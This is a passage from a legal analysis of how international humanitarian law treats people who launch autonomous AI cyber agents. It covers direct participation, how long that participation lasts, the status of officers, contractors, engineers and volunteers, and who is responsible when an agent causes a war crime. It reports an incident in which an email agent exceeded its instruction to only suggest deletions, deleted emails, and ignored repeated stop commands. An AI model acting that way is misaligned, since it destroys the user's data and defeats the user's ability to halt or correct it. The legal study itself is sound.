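On the opposing view, the agent is a means of warfare, so launching it is using a weapon, and a civilian who uses a weapon against an enemy army takes a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's treatment of delayed and remote weapons, such as mines and computer network attacks, supports this view. The ICRC regards the causal link between "the employment of such means" and the harm as direct, so the act that matters is a person's use of the device. What the device does next is part of how that act causes harm.

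Grimal and Pollard apply this reasoning to their case of the civilian whose malicious code waits for a weakness in the enemy's firewall. They argue that using AI to trigger the attack after a delay of unknown length does not break the causal chain. Because no harm has occurred when the code is released, they judge causation by the harm likely to follow. The civilian directly participates in hostilities even under the ICRC's narrow test.

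Their case is consistent with Saito and colleagues' view, because although the code chooses the moment, its author has already decided what it will do. The case shows that the causal link can remain intact even when a program chooses when to attack with nobody watching. Otherwise, hardly any release of malware would be direct participation. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* that cyber tools tend towards autonomy by nature, since people program them ahead of time to perform a task.

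The dispute is therefore about the difference between decisions a person wrote into a program and decisions the program generates. There are several reasons to doubt that this difference can determine who participates in hostilities.

The ICRC's examples do not follow the test of who makes the operative decisions. In the drone strike, the radio operator who passes on orders decides nothing about the target or the method, but the ICRC counts the operator as a direct participant. The engineer who designed a mine decided how much pressure would set it off, whereas the person who lays it may decide only where it goes. Under this test, the engineer would have a better claim to be a direct participant than the radio operator, but the ICRC treats weapons design as indirect participation.

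Direct and indirect participation also differ in whether a person takes part in harming the enemy personally. Experts at the ICRC's meetings stressed that preparing or enabling "someone else" to take a direct part is not direct participation. A munitions worker enables soldiers, who then decide whether to fire. The volunteer at the fuel base does not enable another person who could change their mind, disobey or decide to use the agent against something else, so the comparison with capacity-building fails.

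Treating the agent as a person would not help the volunteer either. A volunteer who told a human hacker to disrupt fuel at the base by any method would be ordering a hostile act, which both the Israeli Supreme Court and the ICRC would treat as direct participation. Saito and colleagues reach a different answer only by treating the agent as independent enough to break the causal link but not enough of a person to be a fellow participant, two positions that are hard to justify together.

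They also say that Schmitt's wider reading of the integral-part test cannot solve the problem, because it too presupposes that other people carry out the attack. But Schmitt would apply the test to people who act alone. On that reading, the launch passes the test because it was obviously an integral part of the conduct that stopped the pumps.

Governments that dislike the ICRC's tests would probably be even readier to call this direct participation. The British manual on the law of armed conflict, as quoted by Wallace and colleagues, treats direct participation as a question of fact. It says that civilians who sabotage military installations take a direct part and that those who work in munitions factories do not. Stopping an army's fuel pumps through the army's own network looks much more like sabotage than factory work. Wallace and colleagues add that states engaged in military operations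 consider all the circumstances and do not insist that all three of the ICRC's requirements be met.

No state seems to have addressed the volunteer's case directly. Liivoja and Väljataga observe that lawyers have discussed cyber operations and autonomous weapons separately, and that the UN talks on autonomous weapons had "studiously avoided" the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon.

### A munition that picks its own target

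One way to test Saito and colleagues' argument is to apply it to a physical weapon. Suppose a civilian fires a small winged munition towards the fuel base. It circles for half an hour, compares its camera images with patterns it learned from thousands of pictures, and dives on one of eleven tanker trucks. When the civilian fired it, nobody had decided which truck it would destroy, or even whether it would destroy one.

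A civilian who fires an explosive munition at an enemy base takes a direct part in hostilities, even if the munition selects its own target after launch. If the system's later decisions broke the causal link, the civilian would keep protection from attack despite an obviously hostile act. That rule would also reward civilians for choosing more advanced weapons, since they would lose protection if they aimed a rocket at a particular truck but not if they let the munition select the target.

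Saito and colleagues might reply that the munition carries out a decision that somebody encoded, to attack whatever looks like a military truck. But the civilian who fired it did not encode that decision, and perhaps nobody did explicitly, because the manufacturer trained the munition on pictures instead of writing a rule. If the civilian's choice to use a device with that behaviour is enough, the volunteer's choice to use an agent that looks for a way to stop fuel pumps should be enough too.

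A better reply is that the munition can only fly, dive and explode, within a small area and a short time, and the person who fires it knows this. The agent may choose a method that the volunteer could not have imagined. This difference matters for whether a careful attacker should use such an agent at all, but it seems less relevant to whether the volunteer took part. A person who intends to stop the pumps and sends out something likely to stop them has taken part in stopping them, whatever method it uses.

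The munition also shows a limit of the five levels, because it fits none of them. The person who fires it chooses the method but not the target. At Levels 1 to 3 the person names the target, and at Levels 4 and 5 the system chooses both. A single scale from more to less specific cannot represent the choice of method and the choice of target separately.

### A goal too vague to be an operation

The argument that the agent is only a weapon is weaker when the agent's instructions are very general. Suppose the volunteer gives an agent some money and access to a cloud account and types "help our side win the war". For a week the agent translates news reports, raises donations and writes letters to foreign politicians. On the ninth day it finds a weakness in an enemy radar network and switches off a radar.

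Here too, the agent is an object that the volunteer launched, but it is difficult to call the launch a hostile act. The ICRC restricts direct participation to specific acts that are likely to cause the required harm, and says that preparing "a general campaign of unspecified operations" does not qualify. When the volunteer typed the instruction, no radar or attack was involved, and there was no particular reason to expect either. The agent might have gone on writing letters, and raising donations and spreading propaganda are not direct participation even when a person does them.

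So whether an object is a weapon cannot settle whether a person's act counts as direct participation. A rifle is always a weapon, but handing one over is not the same as firing it. Saito and colleagues are right that some instructions contain too little for an operation to exist when the person acts, even if they draw the line in the wrong place.

The ICRC's example of the loaded aircraft helps to find a better place to draw the line. People who load bombs for an attack on military objectives in an area of hostilities take a direct part, even if the crew will select the target only during the flight. When the bombs are loaded, it is settled that there will be an attack, roughly where, and against what kind of thing, but not the exact target. The fuel-base instruction settles more, because it names the base. An instruction to disrupt an army's fuel supply anywhere in a region would settle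 about as much as is settled when the bombs are loaded, and should probably count as well, whereas an instruction to "help our side win the war" settles almost nothing.

The aircraft has a human crew, so Saito and colleagues could still object that a person makes the final decision. But the example at least answers their point about concreteness, because it shows that an operation can be specific enough for the law even when its target has not been chosen.

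The likely effect of the launch also matters. Launching an agent with the same vague sentence is more likely to count as direct participation if the volunteer has connected it to tools that are useful only for breaking into military networks, because an attack is then the expected result. If the agent has almost no chance of getting past the base's defences, launching it may meet the Tallinn experts' threshold of harm, which takes account of intention, but not the ICRC's.

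If the goal is very vague, possibly nobody takes a direct part in switching off the radar. The personal assistant in Grimal and Pollard's last case is an even clearer example, because its owners only talk about supporting an armed group and never ask it to do anything. The enemy may still attack the agent and its server if they are military objectives, so this gap is less alarming than it sounds. But the enemy is not allowed to kill the person who typed the goal. That person could still become a participant later, for instance by reading about the radar in the agent's report and telling it to do the same to the other radars.

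For the fuel base, then, the better answer is that the volunteer took a direct part by launching the agent.

### How long does the participation last?

A civilian loses protection only "for such time as" the participation lasts. Saito and colleagues think that this limit doesn't work for unattended agents. The hacker who launches one does not perform the individual hostile acts, so lawyers cannot count them one by one, nor can they point to continuing human conduct and treat it as one long act. This conclusion follows from their view that the launch is not an act of participation. If it is one, the period of participation has a clear beginning, but its end is harder to determine.

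There are at least three possible answers: participation ends with the launch, lasts as long as the agent runs, or lasts as long as the volunteer can call the agent back. These answers lead to different results on Tuesday at noon, when the agent is inside the base's network and the volunteer is having lunch with colleagues.

| When does participation end? | May the enemy attack the volunteer on Tuesday? | Does the volunteer count as a civilian in a proportionality assessment on Tuesday? |
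| --- | --- | --- |
| At launch | No | Yes |
| When the agent stops | Yes | No |
| When the volunteer can no longer recall the agent | Yes, if a stop command would still work | Only if a stop command would no longer work |

The last column matters because, as Melzer notes, an attacker who strikes a military objective need not take account of people nearby who are directly participating at that moment. If the volunteer is sitting next to a server that the enemy wants to bomb, the volunteer's expected death weighs against the attack unless the volunteer is directly participating at the time. Under all three answers, the enemy may delete the agent or disable the server that runs it, within the usual rules.

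One answer is that the volunteer's direct participation lasts **until launch**. The ICRC's rule for operations that require no travel points to this answer, since it counts only the act and the preparation integral to it. If the volunteer spent Sunday evening writing the instruction for this operation and setting up the accounts, participation runs from then, perhaps with breaks, until the launch at nine on Monday. This answer also fits how lawyers treat mines. A civilian who buries a mine and goes home has stopped participating, although the mine may stay dangerous for decades, and nobody suggests that the enemy may shoot the civilian at any time until it explodes.

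The drawback for the defenders is that they do not know the volunteer exists during the minutes when the volunteer is not protected from attack. They will probably discover the agent on Monday afternoon at the earliest, and by then the volunteer is protected again.

While the agent is running, a defender might argue that the attack is still going on and that the participation therefore is too. The ICRC's wording gives this some support because it refers to the beginning and end of an "act or operation", and at noon on Tuesday the operation is still under way. But the ICRC's description of when a participant's return ends focuses on the person, not the operation. The return ends once the individual has physically separated from the operation, for example by storing the equipment and taking up other activities. A volunteer who has closed the laptop and gone to work has done roughly that.

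This answer would also allow a person to be targeted because of something they may be unable to control. If the agent copied itself to other machines and kept running for a year, the enemy could lawfully kill the volunteer at any time in that year, even if the volunteer regretted the launch and could not undo it. Killing the volunteer would rarely achieve anything, because the agent would keep running and the pumps would be in the same danger. The ICRC says that civilians lose protection because of military necessity, not as a penalty for wrongdoing, and there would be little military necessity for such a killing.

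**Participation could last while the volunteer can recall the agent.** This view is more attractive because it ties the loss of protection to control. A person who can stop an attack and lets it continue seems involved in a way that the mine-layer is not. Similarly, the Tallinn majority considered that a civilian who plants a logic bomb and must later send a command to activate it remains a participant between the two acts.

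However, that civilian still has to do something before the harm can happen, whereas the volunteer does not. Being able to send a stop command is not an act, and the Tallinn experts, as Wallace and colleagues report, held that a civilian must perform an act to participate. The rule would also discourage volunteers from building in a stop command, because doing so would make them targets for two days instead of minutes. Yet a stop command is one of the few ways to limit the damage if the agent strays into a hospital's network. Killing the volunteer might also remove the only person who could end the attack.

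It is also not always clear whether a person can recall an agent. Saito and colleagues describe a February 2026 incident involving an agent built with OpenClaw, software that ordinary people use to run agents. The user had told the agent to look through an inbox and only suggest what to delete. The agent lost this restriction when it condensed its record of the conversation, and it began deleting emails. It ignored repeated commands to stop until the user physically ended the process. A volunteer might wrongly believe on Tuesday that the fuel-base agent would obey a stop command, and an enemy officer would have no way to know whether it would.

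The volunteer's actions after the launch are a better guide to whether participation continues than the volunteer's ability to intervene. Someone who watches the agent's progress, answers its questions or redirects it is still carrying out the operation, like the commander in the drone example, and remains a participant while doing so. The hacker who approves every step participates for the whole session. In the fuel-base example, nobody supervises the agent, so the volunteer is protected on Tuesday. If the volunteer checked in at lunchtime and told the agent to try another part of the network, that would be a new act of participation, ending when the volunteer put the phone away. Merely reading a progress report is a borderline case. Some of the Tallinn experts would count it as participation if the reader were assessing the damage to decide whether to attack again.

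American forces would apply a different rule. Under the US *Law of War Manual*, as Wallace and colleagues quote it, civilians regain protection once they have "permanently ceased" to participate, but those who follow a pattern of participation have no protection between acts. A volunteer who launched only one agent and then deleted the software would have a good claim to protection on Tuesday. A volunteer who had launched two others that month would have a weak claim, and it would probably fail under Grimal and Pollard's rule for people who participate more than twice.

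Repeated launches are the strongest reason for preferring the American rule. A volunteer who starts a new agent every other morning, each running for two days, could keep an enemy base under attack for a year. On the ICRC's reading, if the volunteer works alone and each launch takes ten minutes, the enemy may lawfully attack the volunteer for about thirty hours of that year. Civilian fighters have always been able to go home between attacks, but until now their attacks usually stopped when they left.

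## Whose status counts when soldiers, contractors, developers and volunteers run an agent together?

The law classifies each person who runs a software agent separately, according to their relationship with the armed forces and what they personally do. The agent has no legal status to pass on to them. A civilian contractor who runs an agent with an officer does not gain the officer's combatant immunity or extend civilian protection to the officer.

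According to Rule 86 of the Tallinn Manual (Rule 25 in the first edition), the law of armed conflict does not forbid anyone to take part in cyber operations, but the consequences depend on the person's status. The next five rules cover members of the armed forces, levées en masse, spies, mercenaries and civilians.

*Will the centre hold?* (Mačák, 2023) describes a growing role in military operations for contractors, civilian intelligence staff and other government employees. Organisers can also recruit thousands of volunteers online within hours. Russia has told the UN that it is "very difficult (if not impossible)" to distinguish combatants from non-combatants in virtual space. It is hard to find out who is behind an operation, but once the facts are known, the law is fairly clear about the status of most of the people involved.

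Suppose several people work on the fuel-base agent. An army officer launches it on Monday morning. That afternoon, a civilian intelligence officer gives it stolen passwords for the base, and a contractor adjusts it when it gets stuck. An engineer at an AI company trained the underlying model eight months earlier, and a technician maintains the cloud servers it runs on. Separately, a volunteer at home and a member of an armed group each use their own agents against fuel bases.

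### The officer

The officer is a combatant, so the enemy may attack the officer at any time, however long the agent runs. If the enemy captures the officer, it must treat the officer as a prisoner of war and may not prosecute the officer for stopping the pumps.

Under Rule 87, the officer can lose immunity and prisoner-of-war status by failing to meet the conditions for being a combatant. Article 4A of the Third Geneva Convention states four conditions, including a distinctive sign and arms carried openly, but only for militias and resistance groups outside the regular forces. According to the commentary in Schmitt's first edition, most of the experts thought regular soldiers must meet them too, while a minority thought membership of the armed forces is enough. Most of the experts also thought a state need not give combatant status to its own nationals who fight for the enemy.

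The experts saw little use for the requirement to carry arms openly in cyber operations, even if a computer or program counts as a weapon. They took the uniform requirement more seriously but disagreed about when it applies. Some held that cyber operators must always wear a uniform to keep their immunity, however far they are from the fighting or from civilians. Others thought a uniform is necessary only where an attacker might otherwise confuse civilians with soldiers. Their example is a military cyber centre among similar civilian buildings, where raiders would find it harder to identify the centre if its staff wore ordinary clothes. A few would excuse operators from wearing a uniform only inside something that must carry its own markings, such as a warship.

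Suppose the agent runs for two days, and enemy commandos capture the officer at home, wearing jeans, while the agent is still inside the base's network. If the officer's attack lasts as long as the agent runs, the officer was out of uniform for part of it and could lose immunity. The better view is probably that the officer's own part ended at launch, because a uniform identifies only the person wearing it, not a program. An officer who launched the agent in jeans from a café would have a much weaker claim to immunity.

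### The intelligence officer

States often combine military and intelligence staff in cyber work. Britain's National Cyber Force, for example, is a partnership between the two.

The intelligence officer is a civilian unless the agency has become part of the armed forces. Article 43 of Additional Protocol I lets a state incorporate a paramilitary or armed police agency into its armed forces. The state must notify its enemies, but the agency's members become combatants even if the state fails to do so. Most of the Tallinn experts thought this option does not cover intelligence agencies, while a minority thought a state may incorporate any body it likes.

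A civilian intelligence officer who gives the agent passwords for this particular base almost certainly takes a direct part in hostilities. The enemy may attack the officer while that participation lasts and may prosecute the officer if captured. If a unit of intelligence staff is organised enough to count as an armed group, the enemy may also attack its members between operations.

The same issue arose when the CIA operated armed drones. A US Justice Department memorandum concluded that the involvement of CIA staff did not in itself violate the law of war, but that they would have no immunity from prosecution in the country where the strike took place. Germany's federal prosecutor later treated CIA staff who ran drone strikes in Pakistan as armed forces in a non-international conflict. This did not give them immunity either, because nobody has it in such a conflict.

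In the law of armed conflict, a spy is only someone who gathers information secretly or under false pretences in territory the enemy controls. A soldier caught doing this loses prisoner-of-war status. The definition covers someone who enters the fuel base disguised as a cleaner to copy passwords, but not someone who steals them over a network from their own capital.

### The contractor

The contractor is also a civilian. Adjusting the agent so it can get past this base's defences is an integral part of a specific operation, so the contractor takes a direct part in hostilities while doing it.

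The answer may change if the army hires a whole company to carry out cyber attacks. Most of the Tallinn experts would treat such a company as an organised armed group belonging to the state, so the enemy could also attack its fighting staff between operations. A minority thought that a contract alone was not enough to make the company belong to the state.

Contractors authorised to accompany the army become prisoners of war if captured. Some of the Tallinn experts thought that they keep this status even if they take part in hostilities, although they have no immunity from prosecution. On that view, the enemy could hold a contractor as a prisoner of war and also try them for sabotage.

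A contractor is a mercenary under Article 47 of the Protocol only if he or she meets six conditions, so high pay alone is not enough. Mercenaries must have been specially recruited to fight in the conflict, must actually take a direct part, and must be motivated mainly by private gain. They must also not be nationals of a party or residents of territory a party controls, not belong to a party's armed forces, and not be on official duty as members of another state's forces. A programmer from a neutral country who breaks into the fuel base for a large fee could meet all six, even while working alone and far from the battlefield. Mercenaries have no immunity and no right to prisoner-of-war status.

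### The engineer and the technician

The engineer may never have heard of the fuel base. *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations* (Greipl, D’Cunha and colleagues, 2025), a study by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, compares developing and selling malware to making and selling munitions, and concludes that neither is direct participation in hostilities. It reaches the same conclusion about company staff who look for undiscovered software flaws, even if the company shares these with an army. The argument for protecting the engineer is even stronger, because a general language model has mostly civilian uses.

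The comparison with munitions works less well for software built for one target, because a shell can hit anything within range but malware may work against only one system. Rodenhäuser, a co-author of the study, accepts elsewhere, as the Tallinn experts did, that writing such malware for an army can be direct participation. So if the engineer had spent a week training the model on a replica of the fuel base's network for this attack, he or she would probably have taken a direct part in hostilities during that week, but would be protected from attack again by the time the agent ran.

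A captor cannot prosecute the engineer for taking part in hostilities if the engineer took no part in them, but might prosecute the engineer under a law against helping others commit computer crimes.

The technician's position is usually simpler, because the Tallinn experts agreed that general maintenance of computer equipment is not direct participation. But if the defenders disable one of the agent's servers on Monday night, and the technician, who knows what it is for, restores it so that the attack can continue, the repair looks like an integral part of the attack. Greipl and colleagues similarly say that defending military networks against cyber operations could be direct participation, whereas sharing threat warnings to protect civilian systems is not.

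They also point out that people who defend a power company's network may not know whether the intruder is a criminal or an army, which makes it hard to say that their work was meant to help one side in the war. For the same reason, a technician who restores the agent's server only because an alarm went off, without knowing what runs on it, should keep civilian protection.

### AI company staff in 2026

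Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in late February to put its models on a classified network of the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense is now called. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that security-cleared "forward-deployed" engineers will help the government and that cleared safety researchers will also be involved. The models run only in the cloud. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports that OpenAI manages the safety systems around them, including classifiers that help check for forbidden uses.

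These engineers are civilians, because working for a military supplier does not make anyone a member of the armed forces. In the software industry, "forward-deployed" means working closely with a customer, not near the front. Keeping a model running on a military network is general maintenance, and adapting it to the department's routine needs is capacity-building. Nothing public about the agreement shows that the engineers take a direct part in hostilities. An engineer would do so by sitting with a targeting team and rewriting the model's instructions until it could rank the radars for that night's strike. The safety researchers are further from direct participation, since blocking a forbidden request does not harm the enemy.

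*Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes a case closer to military operations. During the war with Iran, technology experts built prototype apps inside US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and supplies. If they were civilians, building an app to plan cargo flights in general would be capacity-building, but building one to plan the delivery of bombs for a particular raid could be an integral part of that raid. If they were members of the armed forces, they were combatants whatever they built.

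Such cases will probably become more common. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) uses lawsuit records to describe close ties between the US military and Anthropic, Google and xAI, as well as OpenAI.

### The volunteer

If launching the agent is direct participation, the enemy may attack the volunteer during the launch and prosecute them afterwards. Greipl and colleagues think many would agree that people who start a delayed cyber operation lose protection from attack only while they control its deployment or effects. This is close to the view that protection returns when the volunteer can no longer recall the agent. The UN Charter further protects a volunteer in a neutral country by restricting attacks on that country's territory.

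The volunteer would have immunity as a member of an organised group that belongs to a state and meets the four conditions. The IT Army of Ukraine is the best-known group that might qualify. It describes its mission as helping Ukraine win by "crippling aggressor economies" and blocking financial, infrastructural and government services. Rodenhäuser explains that members of a volunteer cyber army are not combatants merely because of its name. They must either be formally incorporated into the state's armed forces or belong to an organised group under a command responsible to the state. A group can belong to a state without a formal agreement, for instance if the government says on social media that the group acts on its behalf. But a group that coordinates only through online channels anyone can join would probably not be organised enough.

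The Tallinn experts also thought it highly unlikely that a purely virtual group would qualify, partly because it would struggle to enforce the law of armed conflict among its members. Greipl and colleagues are slightly more open to the idea, and think a decentralised command might be enough if the group had, for example, a code of conduct, insignia and central recruitment. But they note doubts about whether penalties such as criticism or exclusion from the group amount to a disciplinary system.

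An IT Army volunteer who has not joined the armed forces is therefore most likely a civilian, and whether the enemy may attack them depends on what they target. Under the ICRC's test, taking a bank's website offline usually falls below the threshold of harm, so the enemy may prosecute the volunteer but may not use military force against them. Disrupting an army's fuel supply reaches the threshold. Losing protection is not a punishment, so a volunteer who attacks only military targets, as the law requires, runs a greater risk of being lawfully killed than one who harasses banks, even though this seems unfair.

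In 2023 the ICRC published eight rules for civilian hackers, which Rodenhäuser reproduces with their legal sources:

1. Do not direct cyber attacks against civilian objects.
2. Do not use tools that spread automatically and damage military and civilian objects indiscriminately.
3. When attacking a military objective, do everything feasible to limit the effects on civilians.
4. Leave medical and humanitarian facilities alone.
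5. Do not attack things that the population needs to survive or that could release dangerous forces.
6. Do not threaten violence to spread terror among civilians.
7. Do not encourage others to violate the law of armed conflict.
8. Follow these rules even if the enemy does not.

The rules restate existing law, and breaking most of them can be a war crime. Rodenhäuser argues that the rules bind civilians because many treaty prohibitions are not limited to soldiers, and because courts have convicted civilians of war crimes, including German industrialists after the Second World War. Following the rules does not make a volunteer a combatant. The second rule is especially relevant to agents, because an agent may copy itself to machines its user never chose.

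A volunteer could also have immunity as part of a levée en masse. Its members need no uniform or organisation, but they must carry arms openly and respect the laws of war. The Tallinn experts applied this category to cyber operations in Rule 88, but one person or a small group is not enough, and it is unclear whether a large share of the people with the necessary skills would be. The experts questioned whether the category covers operations against military objectives other than the invading forces. Most of them also required a physical invasion, so a cyber attack with comparable effects would not be enough. There have been virtually no levées en masse in modern conflicts, according to research that Mačák cites.

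Software agents might remove the need for hacking skill, because a person who cannot hack can still give an agent a goal in ordinary language. If half the inhabitants of a town used agents against an approaching army, they could plausibly claim to be a levée en masse. The fuel-base volunteer could not, even with a thousand agents, because a levée en masse consists of inhabitants and the agents are only equipment.

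Greipl and colleagues advise states to keep civilians out of activities close to the hostilities where feasible, and otherwise to integrate them into the armed forces or at least warn them of the risks. Integration would give volunteers immunity and prisoner-of-war status, but the enemy could then attack them at any time.

### The member of an armed group

Suppose the armed group is fighting its own government, and one of its members launches an agent against a government fuel base. This is a non-international conflict, so the member has neither immunity nor prisoner-of-war status.

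Whether the government may attack a member of an armed group between operations depends on the disputed concept of a continuous combat function. The ICRC counts people as part of a group's fighting forces only if their lasting role involves direct participation in hostilities. A member whose regular job is to launch agents has such a role and is a lawful target at all times, including during long periods when the agents operate on their own. A lone volunteer who launches the same agent regains protection from attack between operations. Members who recruit online, produce propaganda or provide political leadership remain civilians. By the same reasoning, a member who only trains the group's models also remains a civilian, because this work resembles making weapons.

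Some of the Tallinn experts accepted this limit, but others thought that membership of an organised armed group is enough. They all agreed that if a group has military and political wings, only the military wing counts. The United States also takes a broader view than the ICRC. *Totality of the Circumstances* objects that the enemy may attack a state's support troops at any time, while people who do similar work for an armed group are protected unless they take a direct part in hostilities. DoD (2015), the US *Law of War Manual*, cites the ICRC's own 1987 commentary, which says that members of armed forces or armed groups "may be attacked at any time".

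The ICRC draws this distinction because members of an armed group are harder to identify than a state's soldiers. Soldiers have formal membership and usually a uniform, but an armed group may have neither, and its drivers look like any other drivers. If membership were enough to make someone a target, soldiers would kill more people who only appeared to belong. This argument is weaker when an army has reliable evidence of membership, such as a captured payroll, and stronger for online groups, where "joining" may mean only opening a chat channel.

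When an armed group fights in a war between states, its members can have combatant immunity if the group belongs to one of those states and the members meet the four conditions. Members of a group that fights for its own reasons have no immunity, even if they wear uniforms. The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether the enemy may attack members of such an independent group at any time or only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

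### People in the same room

These differences affect how an attacker assesses a strike on people who work together. Suppose the officer, the intelligence officer, the contractor and the technician are in one operations room on Monday afternoon, while the intelligence officer and the contractor are helping the agent. If the enemy bombs the room, it has to count only the technician's expected death as civilian harm in the proportionality assessment. If the same four people meet there at noon on Tuesday, while the agent runs unattended, the enemy must also count the intelligence officer and the contractor because, on the ICRC's reading, they have regained civilian protection.

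The table uses the ICRC's tests and assumes a war between states, except in the last row. It also assumes that the intelligence officer, the contractor, the engineer, the technician and the volunteer have not joined the armed forces.

| Person | May the enemy attack this person? | May the enemy prosecute this person for taking part? | Is this person a prisoner of war on capture? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
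| Uniformed officer who launches the agent | Yes, at any time until surrender, capture or incapacity | No | Yes |
| Civilian intelligence officer who supplies passwords | Only while helping with the attack | Yes | No |
| Contractor who adjusts the agent during the operation | Only while doing so, unless the company counts as an armed group | Yes | Possibly, if the army authorised the contractor to accompany it |
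| Engineer who trained the general model months earlier | No | No, because the engineer did not take part | No, unless the army authorised the engineer to accompany it |
| Cloud technician | No, except while knowingly keeping this attack going | Only in that exceptional case | No, unless the army authorised the technician to accompany it |
| Volunteer who launches an agent | During the launch and its preparation, and longer on some views | Yes, except in a levée en masse | No, except in a levée en masse |
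| Member of an armed group in a civil war | At any time with a continuous combat function; otherwise only during direct participation, though the United States disagrees | Yes | No |

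## If an agent does what would be a war crime, can any person be held responsible?

Suppose the officer's agent stops the fuel pumps by switching off an electricity substation that also supplies a hospital. The hospital's backup generator fails, and four patients on ventilators die. A court could convict a soldier who did this on purpose. But the agent is an object and the officer never chose the substation, so it is unclear whether anyone has committed a war crime. Some philosophers and lawyers think such cases can leave nobody responsible, and call this a responsibility gap.

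### The argument for a gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap*, a 2004 article about learning machines in general. People are normally held responsible for a machine because they know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that learns can change the rules it follows during use, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

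Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. Together, the two articles support the following argument:

1. People are responsible for harm only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. An autonomous machine does some things that nobody could foresee or control.
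3. The programmer is not responsible for those things. Sparrow compares programmers to parents, whom nobody blames for what their children do after leaving home.
4. The commander is not responsible either, because the commander's orders do not determine what the machine does.
5. The machine is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
6. Therefore, when such a machine does wrong, nobody is responsible.
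7. A just war requires someone to be responsible for unjustified killing, so it is wrong to use these machines in war.

Only Sparrow drew the conclusion about war. It depends on a principle that allows no gaps in responsibility, which is strict because some deaths in any war are nobody's fault. The philosopher Vincent Müller has replied that such a principle is untenable in practice.

The argument also treats control as all-or-nothing. The officer could not predict that the agent would choose the substation, but could have told it to leave the power supply alone, or tested what it tends to do. Criminal law handles this better, because it distinguishes between people who intend harm, people who knowingly risk it, and people who are unaware of the risk.

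### What a conviction requires

A war crime requires a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), the default requirement is intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the ICC confirmed in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, that foreseeing a possible harm and accepting the risk is not enough.

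Additional Protocol I sets a lower standard for some crimes. Article 85 requires that the accused acted "wilfully", which the ICRC's 1987 commentary interprets as including recklessness but not ordinary negligence. A person is reckless if they accept the possibility of a result without being certain of it. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this interpretation in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. A national court that applies the Protocol might therefore convict someone whom the ICC would acquit.

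The two treaties also differ on whether anyone has to be hurt. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that the Rome Statute punishes launching an unlawful attack, whereas the parallel crimes in the Protocol require death or serious injury. At the ICC, the most important evidence would therefore concern what the officer knew and wanted when launching the agent on Monday morning.

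Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers military commanders who knew or "should have known" of the crimes. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is much easier to prove than intent. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them.

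Article 28 requires a crime by a subordinate. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, points out that every existing form of criminal liability requires a mental element, and that AI as usually understood lacks the necessary awareness. If the agent has committed no crime, the officer cannot be guilty of failing to prevent one.

Command responsibility still applies to the humans in the unit. Suppose one of six people in a cyber unit deliberately directed the agent at the hospital, but investigators cannot find out which one. Heller cites the Yugoslavia tribunal's ruling in the Naser Orić case that prosecutors need not identify the individual culprits if they can show that the culprits belonged to a group under the commander's control. The unit's commander could therefore be convicted even if none of the six were.

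### Three versions of the hospital blackout

**The officer intended it.** The officer wants the patients to die and tells the agent to cut the hospital's power. This is a war crime, and the agent is the means of committing it. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) gives a similar example of someone who deliberately kills or injures patients by interfering with a hospital's computers. Under the draft policy, a cyber operation that could kill people counts as an attack, even if the deaths are an indirect result.

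The officer could also be guilty without wanting any deaths. If the officer wants only to stop the pumps but knows that the hospital will certainly lose power, the charge would be launching an attack knowing that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive.

**The officer knows of a serious risk.** The officer has tested the agent twenty times on a copy of the base's network. In three tests, it stopped the pumps by switching off the substation. The officer has read the results and knows that the hospital gets its power from the same substation, but launches the agent without telling it to leave the substation on.

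On the Katanga reading of Article 30, the ICC would probably acquit the officer, who knew only that the blackout might happen. A prosecutor might argue that the attack was indiscriminate, because courts have sometimes treated indiscriminate attacks as intentional attacks on civilians. The prosecutor's draft gives the example of a destructive worm that spreads to many kinds of computers. The argument would apply to an agent told to disable everything it can reach, but not to one with a single named military target.

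A court that accepts recklessness could find that the officer acted wilfully, but it might still not convict. Article 85 also requires knowledge of excessive civilian harm for the crime of launching a disproportionate attack, so the prosecutor would have to show that the officer had in effect made civilians the object of the attack.

Marta Bo, a researcher in international criminal law, has argued that the Rome Statute's crime of attacking civilians should cover people who knowingly accept the risk of killing them. The Statute leaves some room for this reading because Article 30, which requires intent and knowledge, applies only "unless otherwise provided". But the Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* reports that Bo also found most scenarios would not meet even this lower standard. Working with an autonomous system changes what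 its users notice and understand, so they may never form a clear idea of the risk.

Whether harm is a risk or a near certainty can also depend on where and how often a system is used. Coco mentions the argument that people have the required knowledge if they take a system trained in one environment and use it in another where it will predictably fail. If three tests in twenty ended in a blackout, the risk from one launch is about 15 per cent. If an army launches twenty such agents at twenty bases, each beside a hospital, the probability that at least one hospital loses power is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96 per cent, assuming the launches are independent. The general who orders all twenty knows that at least one hospital will almost certainly lose power, but not which one. A court would have to decide whether to assess the launches together or one at a time.

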